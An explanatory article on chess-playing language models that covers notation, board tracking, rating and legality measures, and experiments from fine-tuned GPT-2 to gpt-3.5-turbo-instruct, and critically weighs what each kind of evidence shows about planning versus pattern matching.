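# Chess in language models: planning, pattern matching and the improvement since GPT-2

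## Chess text, playing strength and the meaning of planning

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and it writes by choosing one piece after another. It can play chess because people record chess games as text. The model receives the list of moves so far and continues it, and the first move it adds is its move. In early 2020, a model trained this way blundered by about move 13. By 2026, the better models were completing whole games legally, and some played strongly.

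It is less clear how language models choose their moves. Ordinary chess engines, such as Stockfish, search through possible moves and replies. Developers don't program a search procedure or the rules of chess into a language model, but training on text may still have produced something that works like planning, a very large stock of patterns, or a mixture. Any of these could produce legal moves and a good rating, so the terms and measurements need some care before the cases are discussed.

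### From a list of moves to a board

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. They are trained to predict the next token. The training program gives the model a stretch of real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. In a chess record, the target is therefore the move the player made, good or bad, and training does not reward winning. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained small models only on game records, and they note that such a model's strategic ability depends strongly on the quality of the games.

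The usual format for these records is Portable Game Notation (PGN). Readers of an internet newsgroup wrote its standard, the *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), so that both people and programs could read it easily. Here are four moves by each side:

```
1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 d6 3. Bc4 Bg4 4. Nc3 g6
```

A capital letter stands for a piece (N is the knight, since K is the king) and a bare square such as e4 means a pawn move. A complete PGN file also carries headers with the players' names, their ratings and the result. Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN) describes only the position at the end of those moves:

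```
rn1qkbnr/ppp2p1p/3p2p1/4p3/2B1P1b1/2N2N2/PPPP1PPP/R1BQK2R w KQkq - 0 5
```

The slashes separate the eight rows of the board, starting from Black's side. Capital letters are White's pieces, lowercase letters are Black's, and digits give the number of consecutive empty squares. The fields after the board give the side to move (w for White), the remaining castling rights, any *en passant* target square, the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the number of the coming move.

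The FEN line lists where every piece stands, while the PGN line lists only the moves, so a model reading PGN has to work out the position by applying every move in turn from the initial position. For example, Black's bishop is on g4 at move 5 because Black put it there at move 3 and it hasn't been moved or captured since. FEN also gives the castling rights in four letters, while in PGN they have to be inferred from the absence of any king or rook move. PGN's advantage is that it records the game's history. A FEN line cannot show whether the position has occurred before, which matters for draws by repetition.

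According to Toshniwal and colleagues, a model that continues a game record legally has to infer whose turn it is, represent the locations of all the pieces of both colours, select one that can move, and move it as the rules allow. Predicting the move the player chose also takes some grasp of strategy. Their models used a notation that names the starting square and then the ending square, so f1b5 moves a piece from f1 to b5. To test board tracking, they stop the record after the starting square and check which square the model predicts next. In their example, the record stops after "f1", where a white bishop has five legal destinations. If the model predicts g1, it has probably lost track of which piece is on f1, since a bishop cannot move sideways. If it predicts g2, where White has a pawn, it may have lost track of the pawn. One score counts only the destination in the record as correct,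 while a more lenient score accepts any legal destination. The lenient score is the better measure of board tracking because it doesn't depend on predicting the player's strategy or preferences.

A model trained on PGN does not necessarily represent the board. It needs to reconstruct the full position only to predict legal moves perfectly. It can predict fairly well from simpler regularities, such as that castling is common around move 6 and that a piece that has just arrived on a square can usually leave it again. Finding out whether a given network tracks the pieces takes experiments.

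### One sacrifice and several ways to find it

The position above contains a famous trap called Légal's mate. White's knight on f3 shields the queen from Black's bishop on g4, but White can still play 5. Nxe5, taking a pawn. If Black takes the queen, White mates in two with 6. Bxf7+ Ke7 7. Nd5# (+ means check and # means mate). If Black takes the knight instead, White's queen takes the bishop, leaving White a pawn ahead.

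Suppose a model plays 5. Nxe5. It may have done so by *memorisation*, reproducing a move from the same position or game in its training text. This is quite possible, since the trap is a standard one in beginners' books. *Pattern matching*, which is broader, means choosing a move from features of the present position or text without representing what follows. The features here would be a bishop on g4 facing the knight, a white bishop aimed at f7, a second white knight on c3, and a pawn on e5 defended only by another pawn. A player who has learned to associate such features with Nxe5 will also find the move after 4...h6, where the same trap works, even if the player has never seen that position.

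*Look-ahead* means that the player represents later moves of a line and uses them to choose the present one. Here, the player represents Bxf7+ or the knight's arrival on d5 before it happens, and would not choose Nxe5 without that representation. A single line is enough for look-ahead. *Search* means that the player compares several lines before choosing. Here, the player would compare Nxe5 with a quiet move such as d3 and, within Nxe5, Black's capture of the queen with the capture of the knight.

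Psychologists describe the same steps in human players, who generate candidate moves, imagine the opponent's replies and their own answers, evaluate the resulting positions, and then decide (*Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*).

Engines do this on a large scale. The Stockfish project's FAQ explains the basic method, minimax, which assigns a value to each position at the end of a line, assumes that each side picks what is best for itself, and chooses the move with the best outcome against the best reply. Légal's mate is five half-moves deep. At about 30 legal moves a turn, a complete search to that depth covers some 24 million lines, so engines discard most branches early. Stockfish 15.1 considers only about 1.5 moves per half-move at depth 50, and it misses some short mates as a result.

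*Planning* here means choosing a move because of future moves represented either inside the network or in written reasoning. A network can plan within a single forward pass, one run from input to output with nothing written in between. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can also plan in that text. A written line of moves counts as planning only if it helps determine the choice. It doesn't count if the model had already settled on Nxe5 and would have played it regardless of the text.

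An *internal board* is a representation of where the pieces stand, held in the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and used in choosing moves. It is separate from planning, because a model could have a perfect internal board without looking even one move ahead.

If Black plays 4...Nc6 instead of 4...g6, then 5. Nxe5 is a blunder, because the knight recaptures on e5 and protects the bishop from there. White has lost a knight for a pawn. A crude pattern matcher would still play 5. Nxe5. A player who looks ahead would avoid it, but so would a better pattern matcher whose pattern includes "no black knight on c6", and both would get the two positions right. With enough patterns, the moves of these two players become hard to tell apart, so an experimenter has to look inside the network or find positions that the patterns do not cover.

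### Strong human players do both

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds and asked them to rebuild each one from memory. On middlegame positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Chase and Simon concluded that strong players see the board in chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces such as a castled king behind its pawns.

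A further test helps separate memorisation from pattern matching. The master recognised four of nine positions, each within a second, but recalled them only slightly better than the other five (83% against 79%), so knowing the game added little to knowing the patterns.

That result came from a small sample of three players, and later work has qualified it. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes a 1996 meta-analysis by Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon, which found that experts have a slight but robust advantage even on random boards, perhaps because a few small chunks occur there by chance.

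Views on the role of calculation have changed more. Chase and Simon relied on the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's finding that masters consider no more moves than weaker players but are better at choosing which ones to consider. According to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, de Groot mostly compared grandmasters with players far above average, and studies with a wider range of players find that stronger ones search more. Campitelli and Gobet found that skill strongly affected search depth when the positions were complex enough. Experts rely mostly on pattern recognition when positions are simple or time is short.

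So evidence that a player matches patterns is not evidence against planning, because the same player can use patterns to propose Nxe5 and calculation to check it. The engine Leela Chess Zero similarly uses a neural network to suggest moves and search to check them.

### How legality compounds

The legal-move rate is the share of a model's proposed moves that the rules allow. High rates can be misleading, because a game needs many legal moves in a row. If each move is legal with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* legal moves in a row is *p* to the power *n*. The chance of 40 legal moves in a row is about 13% at a rate of 95% and about 92% at 99.8%. A model needs a rate of 98.3% to have an even chance of making 40 legal moves in a row.

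Independence is a rough assumption. If failures are concentrated in a minority of games, more games are completed than the formula predicts. Retries have a much larger effect. If the model with a 95% legal-move rate gets three attempts at each move, again assumed to be independent, its chance of completing 40 moves rises from 13% to 99.5%. A legal-move rate therefore means little unless we know how many attempts the model had and how the experimenters treated answers they could not read.

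### Ratings

Legality is also no measure of strength: a program that picks legal moves at random has a perfect legal-move rate and plays terribly. For strength, researchers mostly use the Elo rating, which turns game results into a number. A win counts 1 and a draw one half, and the formula predicts a player's average score from the difference in ratings:

```
expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))
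```

Turned round, it gives the rating difference that a score implies:

```
rating difference = 400 × log10(score / (1 − score))
```

Suppose a model scores 64% against an opponent rated 1300. The estimated rating difference is 400 × log₁₀(0.64/0.36), or about 100 points, which puts the model at 1400. With 100 games and no draws, the standard error of the score is the square root of 0.64 × 0.36 / 100, or 4.8 percentage points. The 95% interval is 54.6% to 73.4% for the score and about +32 to +176 for the rating difference. Even if the opponent's rating is exact, the model's could plausibly be anywhere from 1332 to 1476. Four times as many games would narrow the interval for the difference to between +65 and +137. Draws reduce the uncertainty. A model that wins or loses every game has no finite estimate.

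A rating also depends on the pool of opponents the player faced. The free chess server Lichess warns in *Chess rating systems* that ratings from different servers and federations cannot be compared directly. Lichess uses a newer system, Glicko-2, and starts new players at 1500, while the international federation FIDE uses Elo. Even with a common system, the ratings would not be directly comparable because the players would still differ. Lichess ratings are often higher than FIDE ones, so a rating of 1800 on Lichess does not establish that a model is as strong as a tournament player with a FIDE rating of 1800.

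Many studies use a weakened Stockfish as the opponent, which adds a third scale. In a 2019 note in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247*, the developer Joost VandeVondele explains that the rating labels on the weakened levels come from games at a fixed time control, with one other engine as the anchor. He describes the labels as mostly a matter of internal consistency and calls the link to the outside rating list "a bit weak". A model's score against one of these levels can be compared with the scores of other models that faced the same level under the same conditions, but converting it to a human rating is guesswork.

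Illegal moves can shift a rating further than any of this. Take a model that would score 64% against the 1300-rated opponent if it always moved legally, let it make 40 moves a game, and count any illegal move as a loss:

| Legal-move rate | Chance of 40 legal moves | Score | Implied rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 64% | 1400 |
| 99.8% | 92% | 59% | 1364 |
| 99% | 67% | 43% | 1250 |
| 95% | 13% | 8% | 881 |

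An experimenter who throws out the games with illegal moves would report 1400 in every row.

Some studies grade single moves rather than whole games, using *centipawn loss*, the amount by which a move is worse than the engine's best, in hundredths of a pawn. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) subtracts Stockfish's evaluation after the move from its evaluation before, sets negative results to zero and caps the loss at 1,000. A move that takes White from +1.2 pawns to +0.3 has a loss of 90 centipawns. The paper treats anything under 10 as on par with the engine's choice, 50 to 100 as a noticeable mistake and values far above 100 as blunders. An illegal move counts as 1,000, the same as a move that allows checkmate, so a model that plays an illegal move one time in ten has an average loss of at least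 100, however good its other moves are. The unit no longer really corresponds to a pawn, because Stockfish now scales its evaluation so that an advantage of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Long runs of legal moves in games the model cannot have seen are good evidence that it tracks much of the board, especially when it works from PGN. They don't show whether it tracks every piece or looks ahead. A rating measures how well the model scores against particular opponents under particular rules. Two models could reach the same rating in very different ways, one through sound opening knowledge and the other through tactics.

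To test for an internal board, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a fact such as the piece on a given square from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. A stronger test is to change the activations and see how the model's moves change. If researchers edit the model's representation of the Légal position so that it has a black knight on c6, a model that relies on its internal board should become less likely to play Nxe5. The best evidence for an internal board comes from experiments of this type on a small language model trained on chess.

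Tests for look-ahead apply the same logic to future moves. While the network is choosing a move such as Nxe5, the experimenter tries to read a later move, such as Nd5, from its activations. The experimenter then disrupts that information and checks whether this harms the choice more than disruption elsewhere does. The clearest results come from the network inside Leela, run without its search. A positive result shows that information about future moves affects the current choice, but demonstrating search would require evidence that the network compares alternatives.

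Unfamiliar positions, such as boards with randomly placed pieces, test for memorisation because a model cannot copy its move from a stored game. Good play there could still come from matching very general patterns. Poor play is not clear evidence that a model cannot calculate, just as Chase and Simon's master was not shown to lack that ability when he lost his advantage in recall on random boards. A sharp rise in illegal moves is more informative, because the rules are the same on every board. A model that follows them only in familiar positions has not learned them in general form.

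## GPT-2 trained on game records, 2020 to 2021

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI trained it on about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages, which almost certainly included some chess games. In *Watching a Language Model Learning Chess*, Stöckl (2021) tested all four sizes without additional chess training, giving them opening moves such as e4 d5. The smallest produced strings such as "e8 8 f8)". The next size up produced something closer to chess notation, but it jumped to move 18 and none of its moves were correct. The two largest were no better. Stöckl suspected that the web pages contained too few games, in too many formats, for the models to learn chess.

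Getting GPT-2 to play therefore took fine-tuning, which means continuing the training of a finished model on a narrower kind of text.

### Presser and Branwen's model

In December 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander asked Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher who had already fine-tuned GPT-2 on poetry and folk tunes, whether the model could also play chess. Branwen passed the idea to his collaborator Shawn Presser, who had a working version within a week. Presser trained the largest GPT-2 on the KingBase collection, which holds more than three million games by players rated above 2000. Training took 24 hours on 140 of Google's TPU chips and ran for 400,000 steps of six examples each, 2.4 million in total.

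Each game was one line of text, and Presser kept only three of the PGN headers:

```
[Result "0-1"] [WhiteElo "2715"] [BlackElo "2793"] 1. e4 ...
```

During play, his program put a header of this kind before the moves, with high ratings for both sides and the result 0-1, a win for Black. In the training data, games with such headers were played by strong players and won by Black, so the header should make good moves for Black more probable.

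After an hour of training, the model had learned a good deal of opening theory, but it made an invalid move around move 11. After a day, a game could reach move 14 without one. Presser got longer games by removing the invalid moves. The game he posted to show this runs to move 27, but 16 of its 54 moves are missing, starting with Black's eighth, presumably because he removed them. The remaining moves don't form a legal game, since White sometimes moves twice in a row.

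On 4 January 2020 Presser announced a better filter, which calculated the model's probability for every legal move so that the program could always choose one. Games now reached the endgame, but the model started to blunder at around move 13 in every game. Presser wrote that he and Branwen suspected the model, trained only on PGN, was losing track of the board.

Presser also acknowledged that someone on a Reddit forum had done much the same thing a few months earlier, with better results. That model trained on a billion moves in coordinate notation, which gives the starting and ending squares of each move. Judging by a replay, it could apparently reach move 40 without blundering. It's unclear why it did better. It had several times as much data, since KingBase holds something over 200 million moves, at roughly 75 a game counting both sides. The notation may also have mattered. Coordinate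 notation records which square a piece has left but not what kind of piece it is (g1f3), while PGN usually does the reverse (Nf3), so a model has to work out different parts of the position from each.

### A queen lost on move 13

Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* is Alexander's account of his own game against the model. He played White, by his own admission badly, and won in 26 moves. All 25 of the model's moves were legal. A commenter called ggreer ran the game through an engine and found it close until Black lost its queen. This was the position, with Black to move:

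```
r4rk1/p2nppbp/2pp2p1/2q5/P3NPb1/3BP3/1PP3PP/R1B1QRK1 b - - 5 13
```

White's knight has just moved from c3 to e4, where it attacks the black queen on c5. The queen could have gone safely to b6. The model played 13...Qa5 instead, and White's queen on e1 took it along the open diagonal.

As ggreer pointed out, a black queen moving to a5 often gives check, because White's king starts on e1, on the same diagonal. In this game, Alexander had castled on move 11 and put his queen on e1 on move 12. The model may have been tracking the board but missed those two moves. A simpler explanation is that it wasn't tracking the board and had only learned that Qa5 tends to follow when a knight leaves c3 in this kind of opening. Alexander favoured something like the second explanation. He thought his clumsy opening happened to resemble a standard one, the Indian Game, and the model gave a standard response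 that didn't suit the position.

Another commenter's explanation was that the model predicts how a game will continue and doesn't try to win, so when its opponent plays badly it may predict bad play from both sides. This could have affected Alexander's game, but it doesn't explain why Presser saw blunders in every game, even with headers that indicated strong players. Players rated above 2000 rarely leave a queen to be taken on move 13. It also doesn't explain the illegal moves, which began at about the same point as the blunders when no filter removed them. A player who only lacks foresight still makes legal moves. Their starting together suggests that the model had the wrong representation of the position, or none.

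Many games also leave well-known opening theory at about this stage. That is compatible with Presser's suspicion, since a model reproducing familiar openings wouldn't have needed to track the board until they ran out. In that case, it had never tracked the board at all.

Branwen thought the format made the task needlessly hard. GPT-2 keeps no record of the board between moves, so for each move it has to rebuild the position from the whole history in a single forward pass. In the comments on Slate Star Codex, he argued that a long enough history would exhaust the network's capacity to do this, so that even in principle it could not play as well as a system that kept such a record. He proposed training on pairs of positions and moves instead. This would also have tested his explanation, because if the model still gave away its queen when shown the position, losing track of the board could not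 be the reason. A commenter replied that a typical game of about 70 moves, counting both sides, fits within the 1,024 tokens that GPT-2 can read at once, and doubted that a network with a running memory would do any better.

### The Chess Transformer

In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) fine-tuned the second-largest GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, for 30,000 steps. They used the file of KingBase games that Presser had prepared and a much smaller archive of 11,291 games. The paper gives the size of the larger set as 2.8 million games in the abstract but 2.19 million in the data description. The model then wrote whole games from scratch, playing both sides, with about 1,000 games in each run.

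Many of these games open well. Chess software recognised the English Opening, the Exchange Slav, the King's Indian, the Petroff and the Najdorf variation of the Sicilian, among others. The games average 67 moves, against 73 in the small archive. The player with the higher rating in the header wins 70.9% of them, so the model had learned that higher-rated players tend to win. The games look less like the training games in other ways. White or Black castles kingside in fewer than one game in five, whereas most strong players castle in most of their games.

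The figures for illegal moves are hard to interpret. The paper reports a failure rate of 2–8% per run, which covers both illegal moves and games that were unusable for other reasons. It also gives a figure of 10% for illegal moves, without saying whether this is a share of moves or of games. If one move in ten were illegal, independently of the others, only about one game in a thousand would reach 67 moves without an illegal one. Yet the paper counts 971 new games as valid. Either the 10% refers to something else, or games could count as valid even if they contained illegal moves.

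The sample game printed in the paper suggests that at least some of the games were far from legal. It follows the Najdorf correctly for eight moves and then continues 9. Rxe6+, but White's rooks on a1 and f1 can't reach e6. The bishop on c4 and the knight on d4 both can, and taking on e6 with the bishop is a well-known sacrifice in this type of position. So the model produced a capture that suits the opening but named the wrong piece. By move 18 it writes "axa4+", in which a pawn captures on its own file, which is never legal.

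Noever and colleagues describe the model's play as strong early on and weaker later, but they do not measure its strength. The rating of 2,637 that they mention evidently comes from the headers of the generated games and doesn't measure the quality of the moves. On the small archive, the model's prediction error fell below 0.1, compared with 0.72 on KingBase, and they note that an error this low generally indicates high recall. That amounts to memorising the 11,291 games. They call the question of whether such a model has overfitted (learned its training games too closely) largely philosophical, but it can be tested by giving the model positions that weren't in its training games.

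### Asking the model where the pieces are

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) used the design of the smallest GPT-2 but trained their models from scratch, only on chess games. They trained separate models on 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games, with the moves written in coordinate notation and one token for each square. Their paper, *Learning Chess Blindfolded*, is an earlier version of *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*.

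They ran the test described earlier, in which the model completes a move from its starting square, on 1,000 game histories that did not appear in the training games. Each history was 51 to 100 moves long, counting both sides. They left out pawns, whose moves are too limited to reveal much. In a second version, the starting square belonged to a different piece, one the player could legally have moved but didn't. A model can often guess the move actually played from typical play, because that move is usually sensible, but the other piece may have only pointless moves available.

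| Training games | Legal square, piece actually moved | Legal square, another piece | Exact square played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 26.7% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 42.2% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 52.0% |

Choosing at random among the legal squares would match the player's choice 19.6% of the time. The test supplies the starting square, skips the opening and ignores pawns, so the two middle columns are not legal-move rates for whole games. Still, a model trained on 200,000 games predicted fairly well where most pieces could move, 25 to 50 full moves into games it had never seen. It can't have copied its answers from those games, but the drop from 97.7% to 91.9% suggests that it relied partly on familiar patterns within them.

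Toshniwal and colleagues sorted the model's mistakes by cause. In some, the kind of piece on the starting square couldn't reach the chosen square, so the model had misidentified the piece. In others, something blocked the path, or the move left the player's own king in check. For the piece actually moved, increasing the training set from 15,000 to 200,000 games cut the first kind of error from 168 to 1 in 1,000 prompts. Blocked paths fell only from 48 to 10, and moves that left the king in check from 40 to 12. Identifying the piece on a square requires tracing that one piece back through the game's history, while avoiding the other two errors requires keeping track of several pieces at once.

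The errors involving check were also unevenly spread. When the king was not in check and another piece had to move, the best-trained model without piece labels never exposed its king in 835 cases. When the king was already in check and another piece had to block or capture, the model left the king in check in 7 of 26 cases when the piece was the one the player had chosen, and in 16 of 33 when it was not. These samples are small, but the model evidently fails between a quarter and half of the time in this type of position, despite its average of 97.7%. The paper suggests that the model may be imitating games in which players avoid check, without having learned a general procedure for avoiding it.

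In a further experiment, the researchers inserted a letter naming the piece that moved, such as N for a knight, into a random share of the training moves (15% for the largest set, 25% for the others). The game histories used for testing had no such letters. With 15,000 training games, the letters raised the share of legal ending squares from 74.0% to 88.4% and cut errors about the kind of piece from 168 to 20. Blocked-path errors rose slightly, from 48 to 58, so the letters did not help the model avoid moves through other pieces. With 200,000 games, the letters no longer made a clear difference (97.0% against 97.7%).

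In a more direct test, the game history ends with a piece's letter, such as N for knight, and the model has to name the square of a piece of that kind that can move. After training on 200,000 games, the model named a correct square in all 1,000 cases when the letter matched the kind of piece that moved next in the game, and in 99.6% when it stood for another kind. With 15,000 games, the figures were 91.3% and 89.3%.

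The researchers then restricted each token to drawing on only the 50 most recent tokens, or 25 moves. The share of legal ending squares fell from 74.0% to 69.5% with the smallest training set and from 92.9% to 86.0% with the middle one. The limit applies to each of the network's 12 layers, so information about older moves can still travel forward in stages, which may be why the drop isn't larger. The paper reports a fall to 95.8% with the largest set, but the whole row of figures is identical to the row for a different type of network, so the row may be a copying error.

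These results count against the strong form of Branwen's argument. A network with 85 million parameters, about an eighteenth of the size of Presser's, could rebuild much of the position from move histories two to four times as long as those at which Presser's model began to fail. The researchers also tested LSTMs, an older type of network that reads the moves in order and keeps a running memory of them. As the sceptical commenter had predicted, the LSTMs did worse with every training set, and 93.4% of their ending squares were legal with the largest. The comparison is imperfect because the LSTMs had less than half as many parameters. Still, the limit at move 13 looks like a result of one day's fine-tuning on PGN rather than of the GPT-2 design.

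### More games or a larger model

Stöckl tested whether more data or a larger network would help. He fine-tuned the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2 on datasets of 99,604, 577,202 and 2,163,417 Lichess games, without move numbers. He has no results for the large version on the largest dataset because training took too long. He had each model continue games by itself and counted the legal moves before the first illegal one.

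He used starting points of increasing difficulty. The easiest were five common openings after one move by each side, with five games played from each. He notes that a model can do well here at first just by remembering games. The next were 100 positions taken ten moves into real games outside the training data. The hardest were positions reached after ten random moves, where the history looks nothing like a game between people.

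Starting from the openings, the models trained on the fewest games did clearly worse. The medium network with the middle amount of data did best on average, but that average covers only 25 games, so it is weak evidence that this combination is best. Starting from the real positions, more data helped every network, and network size made no difference. After the random moves, the models made only a few legal moves on average. More data helped again, and size mattered little.

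This collapse means that the models' ability to follow the rules depended on familiar play. Stöckl sampled each token at random from the most likely ones, which together made up 92% of the probability. This makes errors more likely than always taking the most probable token would, but it lowers the counts in all three tests, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

The usual measures for language models were misleading. Prediction accuracy rose fastest and perplexity (roughly, the number of options a model is choosing among) fell fastest in the models with the least data, but these models played the worst chess by his count. This may be because a small set of games is easier to memorize.

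Stöckl also examined two individual positions. In one, the model found the only legal move. The other came from the middlegame of the "Game of the Century", which the 13-year-old Bobby Fischer won in 1956. The previous move had been a capture on the d-file, and the model tried to recapture there with a rook or the queen, although no such move was legal. Recapturing is a very good guess in most games, but as with the rook on e6, the position ruled out the typical reaction.

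He concluded from pictures of the network's activations that it organises information about the board, with one group of neurons responding to rows and another to columns and pieces. But a network that merely distinguished digits from letters would show the same division, because chess notation uses digits for rows and letters for columns and pieces. The pictures do not establish that the network represents which piece is on which square, and he did not test whether changing the activations changed the moves.

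Schmid, Maag and colleagues later trained the GPT-2 design on up to a million games in *Language Models Explore the Linguistics of Chess*, and also found that the amount of data mattered greatly. Their best model averaged up to 50 correct moves a game but still had trouble with some of 67 difficult positions. Marking the start of each game with a special token also reduced errors, so part of the failure rate in such experiments comes from how the text is prepared.

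### What a move filter removes

Presser's filter and the one in Noever and colleagues' playable version, which screened out roughly 10% of moves as illegal, made these models usable as opponents. It is tempting to say that they also hid the failure that matters most. For legality, this is true by construction. A filter of Presser's type keeps the model's probabilities for the legal moves and scales them up so that they add to 100%:

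```
filtered probability = model's probability for the move / total for all legal moves
```

In the Najdorf position where the Chess Transformer wrote the impossible move Rxe6, a hypothetical model might give 60% to that move, 20% to the bishop sacrifice Bxe6 and 20% to all the other legal moves together. The legal moves total 40%, so filtering out illegal moves raises the probability of Bxe6 to 50%. A second model might give 50% to Bxe6, 50% to the other legal moves in the same proportions, and nothing to illegal ones. After filtering, both models would choose each move with the same probability, although without the filter the first would usually have made an illegal move.

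The filter also supplies information about the board, because its list of legal moves comes from a program that tracks the exact position. When a king is in check, the list is usually short, and if there is only one legal reply, the filter determines the move regardless of the model's output. Toshniwal and colleagues' model failed most often in these positions. The filter also helps throughout the game by ensuring that the history the model reads contains only legal moves.

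Presser's games broke down between moves 11 and 14 without the filter. When it was used, the model made bad moves instead of illegal ones, starting at about move 13, so the failure was still visible in the quality of play. In Alexander's game, the filter allowed 13...Qa5 because the move was legal.

Unfiltered play also has a weakness, because a model can make an illegal move without having lost track of the position. If a program samples moves from the model's probabilities, and 1% of the probability falls on illegal moves at each turn, about a third of games will contain an illegal move within 40 turns, even if the model's most probable move is always legal. In such a case, filtering out illegal moves measures playing strength more fairly.

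It is better to keep the filter for playing and also record how often the model's first choice is illegal and how much of its probability falls on illegal moves. Separate counts for positions with the king in check and for positions outside familiar openings would be preferable. Presser's program already calculated the probability of every legal move, so it could have found the second number by adding those probabilities and subtracting the total from one.

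## GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and the chat models of 2023 and 2024

After GPT-2, OpenAI trained much larger models on much more text, and these could play recognisable chess without fine-tuning, though at first the games still broke down early. In his blog post *Debunking the Chessboard*, Mathieu Acher (2023) tested text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, in 73 games, and it made an illegal move in 72 of them. The games lasted 12 moves on average, about as long as those of Presser's fine-tuned GPT-2 without its filter. The illegal moves were correctly written but impossible on the board, typically because the piece could not reach the square.

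ChatGPT, which OpenAI tuned for conversation, became known for funny videos of its illegal moves. The forum post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argued that it could do better with the right prompt and estimated its strength at about 1000 Elo. With such a prompt, its moves were consistently legal until about move 20 or 30, when its play tended to break down. GPT-4 lasted somewhat longer. *A chess game against GPT-4* describes a game in which the model missed one tactic but otherwise played acceptably almost until move 31. At that point its only legal move was Kc6, but it suggested Kxc4. When the player asked for a correction, it offered Kd5 and Kb6, which were also illegal. Toshniwal and colleagues' much smaller model had also done worst in positions with the king in check, where few moves were legal.

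### A prompt that looks like a game record

On 18 September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Although OpenAI had tuned it to follow instructions, it is a completion model, so it continues the text a user sends instead of replying to messages as ChatGPT does.

Grant Slatton (2023) had earlier tried and failed to build a chess bot on GPT-4. He gave it long instructions and descriptions of the board and let it reason in writing, but it lost badly to an engine that searched only one half-move deep. Another user advised him to drop these additions and stay close to a pure list of moves. With GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, he wrote PGN headers that imitated a grandmaster game, added the moves so far, and entered Stockfish's replies by hand. The model readily beat Stockfish's level 4, which he rated at 1700, and lost respectably to level 5, which he rated at 2000. It never attempted an illegal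 move. He estimated its strength at about 1800. An OpenAI employee had already given the same figure, without publishing details, for a model that Slatton took to be GPT-4.

Slatton's thread also quotes a larger, automated test, in which the model played 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4. Of its roughly 8,000 moves, 99.7% were legal, and the longest game lasted 147 moves. The test is very probably Adam Karvonen's, because the forum page *[Link] Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* mentions his public evaluation code, which includes games between the same two models. About 24 moves were therefore illegal. If each ended a game, 13% to 16% of the games ended with an illegal move, depending on whether the 8,000 moves include the games against GPT-4.

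In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) connected the model to Lichess so that anyone could play against it. His headers listed the game as a draw between Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800. Like Presser's GPT-2, the model had to reprocess the whole game for each move. It played at least a few thousand moves without making an illegal one.

The closest it came was when a colleague of Carlini's castled kingside, which PGN writes as O-O, and the model continued the text with "-O", turning its opponent's move into queenside castling (O-O-O). Carlini fixed this by adding a space after the move.

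Carlini concluded that the model maintains a "world model" of the board in its activations. It made thousands of legal moves, many in positions that had never occurred online, which is good evidence that it tracked most of the board, though he could not inspect the activations to check. He also argued that legal play requires thinking at least a move ahead, since a player may not leave the king open to capture. This doesn't follow, because a model can learn to recognise from the current position that a knight between its king and an enemy rook is pinned, without representing the capture that would come next.

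### Illegal moves by the game and by the move

Acher's experiments are the most informative about legality because he recorded what the model wrote each time it failed. With a budget of $100, he collected 878 games played by four OpenAI models, mostly against Stockfish at several strengths. Each model had one attempt at each move. These were his results against Stockfish.

| Model | Type | Games | Games with an illegal move | Illegal share of moves | Rating, illegal moves as losses |
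|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | completion | 439 | 16% | 0.30% | 1696 |
| gpt-4 | chat | 94 | 32% | 0.66% | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat | 30 | 93% | not given | none |
| text-davinci-003 | completion | 52 | 98% | not given | none |

gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct failed to give a legal move 70 times, which is 16% of games but only 0.3% of moves. The games averaged 50 moves, so a small error rate per move adds up. The definition of an illegal move affects the result even more than whether failures are counted per game or per move. In 53 of the 70 cases, the model wrote "1-0", the notation for a win by White, or the start of it. In six it promoted a pawn without naming the new piece (gxh8= where gxh8=Q was needed), and in five it began a written comment, as PGN files often contain. Only six of the 70 were moves that the rules forbid, which is 1.4% of games, or about one move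 in 3,800.

Almost all the "1-0" answers came in games where the model had Black, and it was usually losing. Acher checked 48 of these positions with Stockfish. White had a forced mate in 19 and a large advantage in 25, and the other four were unclear. A human player would have resigned at about the same point. The headers may have encouraged these answers, because both versions Acher used gave the result as 1-0, apparently even in games where the model played Black. Presser had instead set the result to a win for the model's side.

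Acher checked eight real mistakes by hand, apparently the six above and two from another experiment. Three moved a pinned piece and so exposed the king, three jumped over another piece, one captured a pawn of the model's own colour, and one moved a piece to a square it could not reach. The first two kinds of error were also the ones that more training data had reduced least in Toshniwal and colleagues' models.

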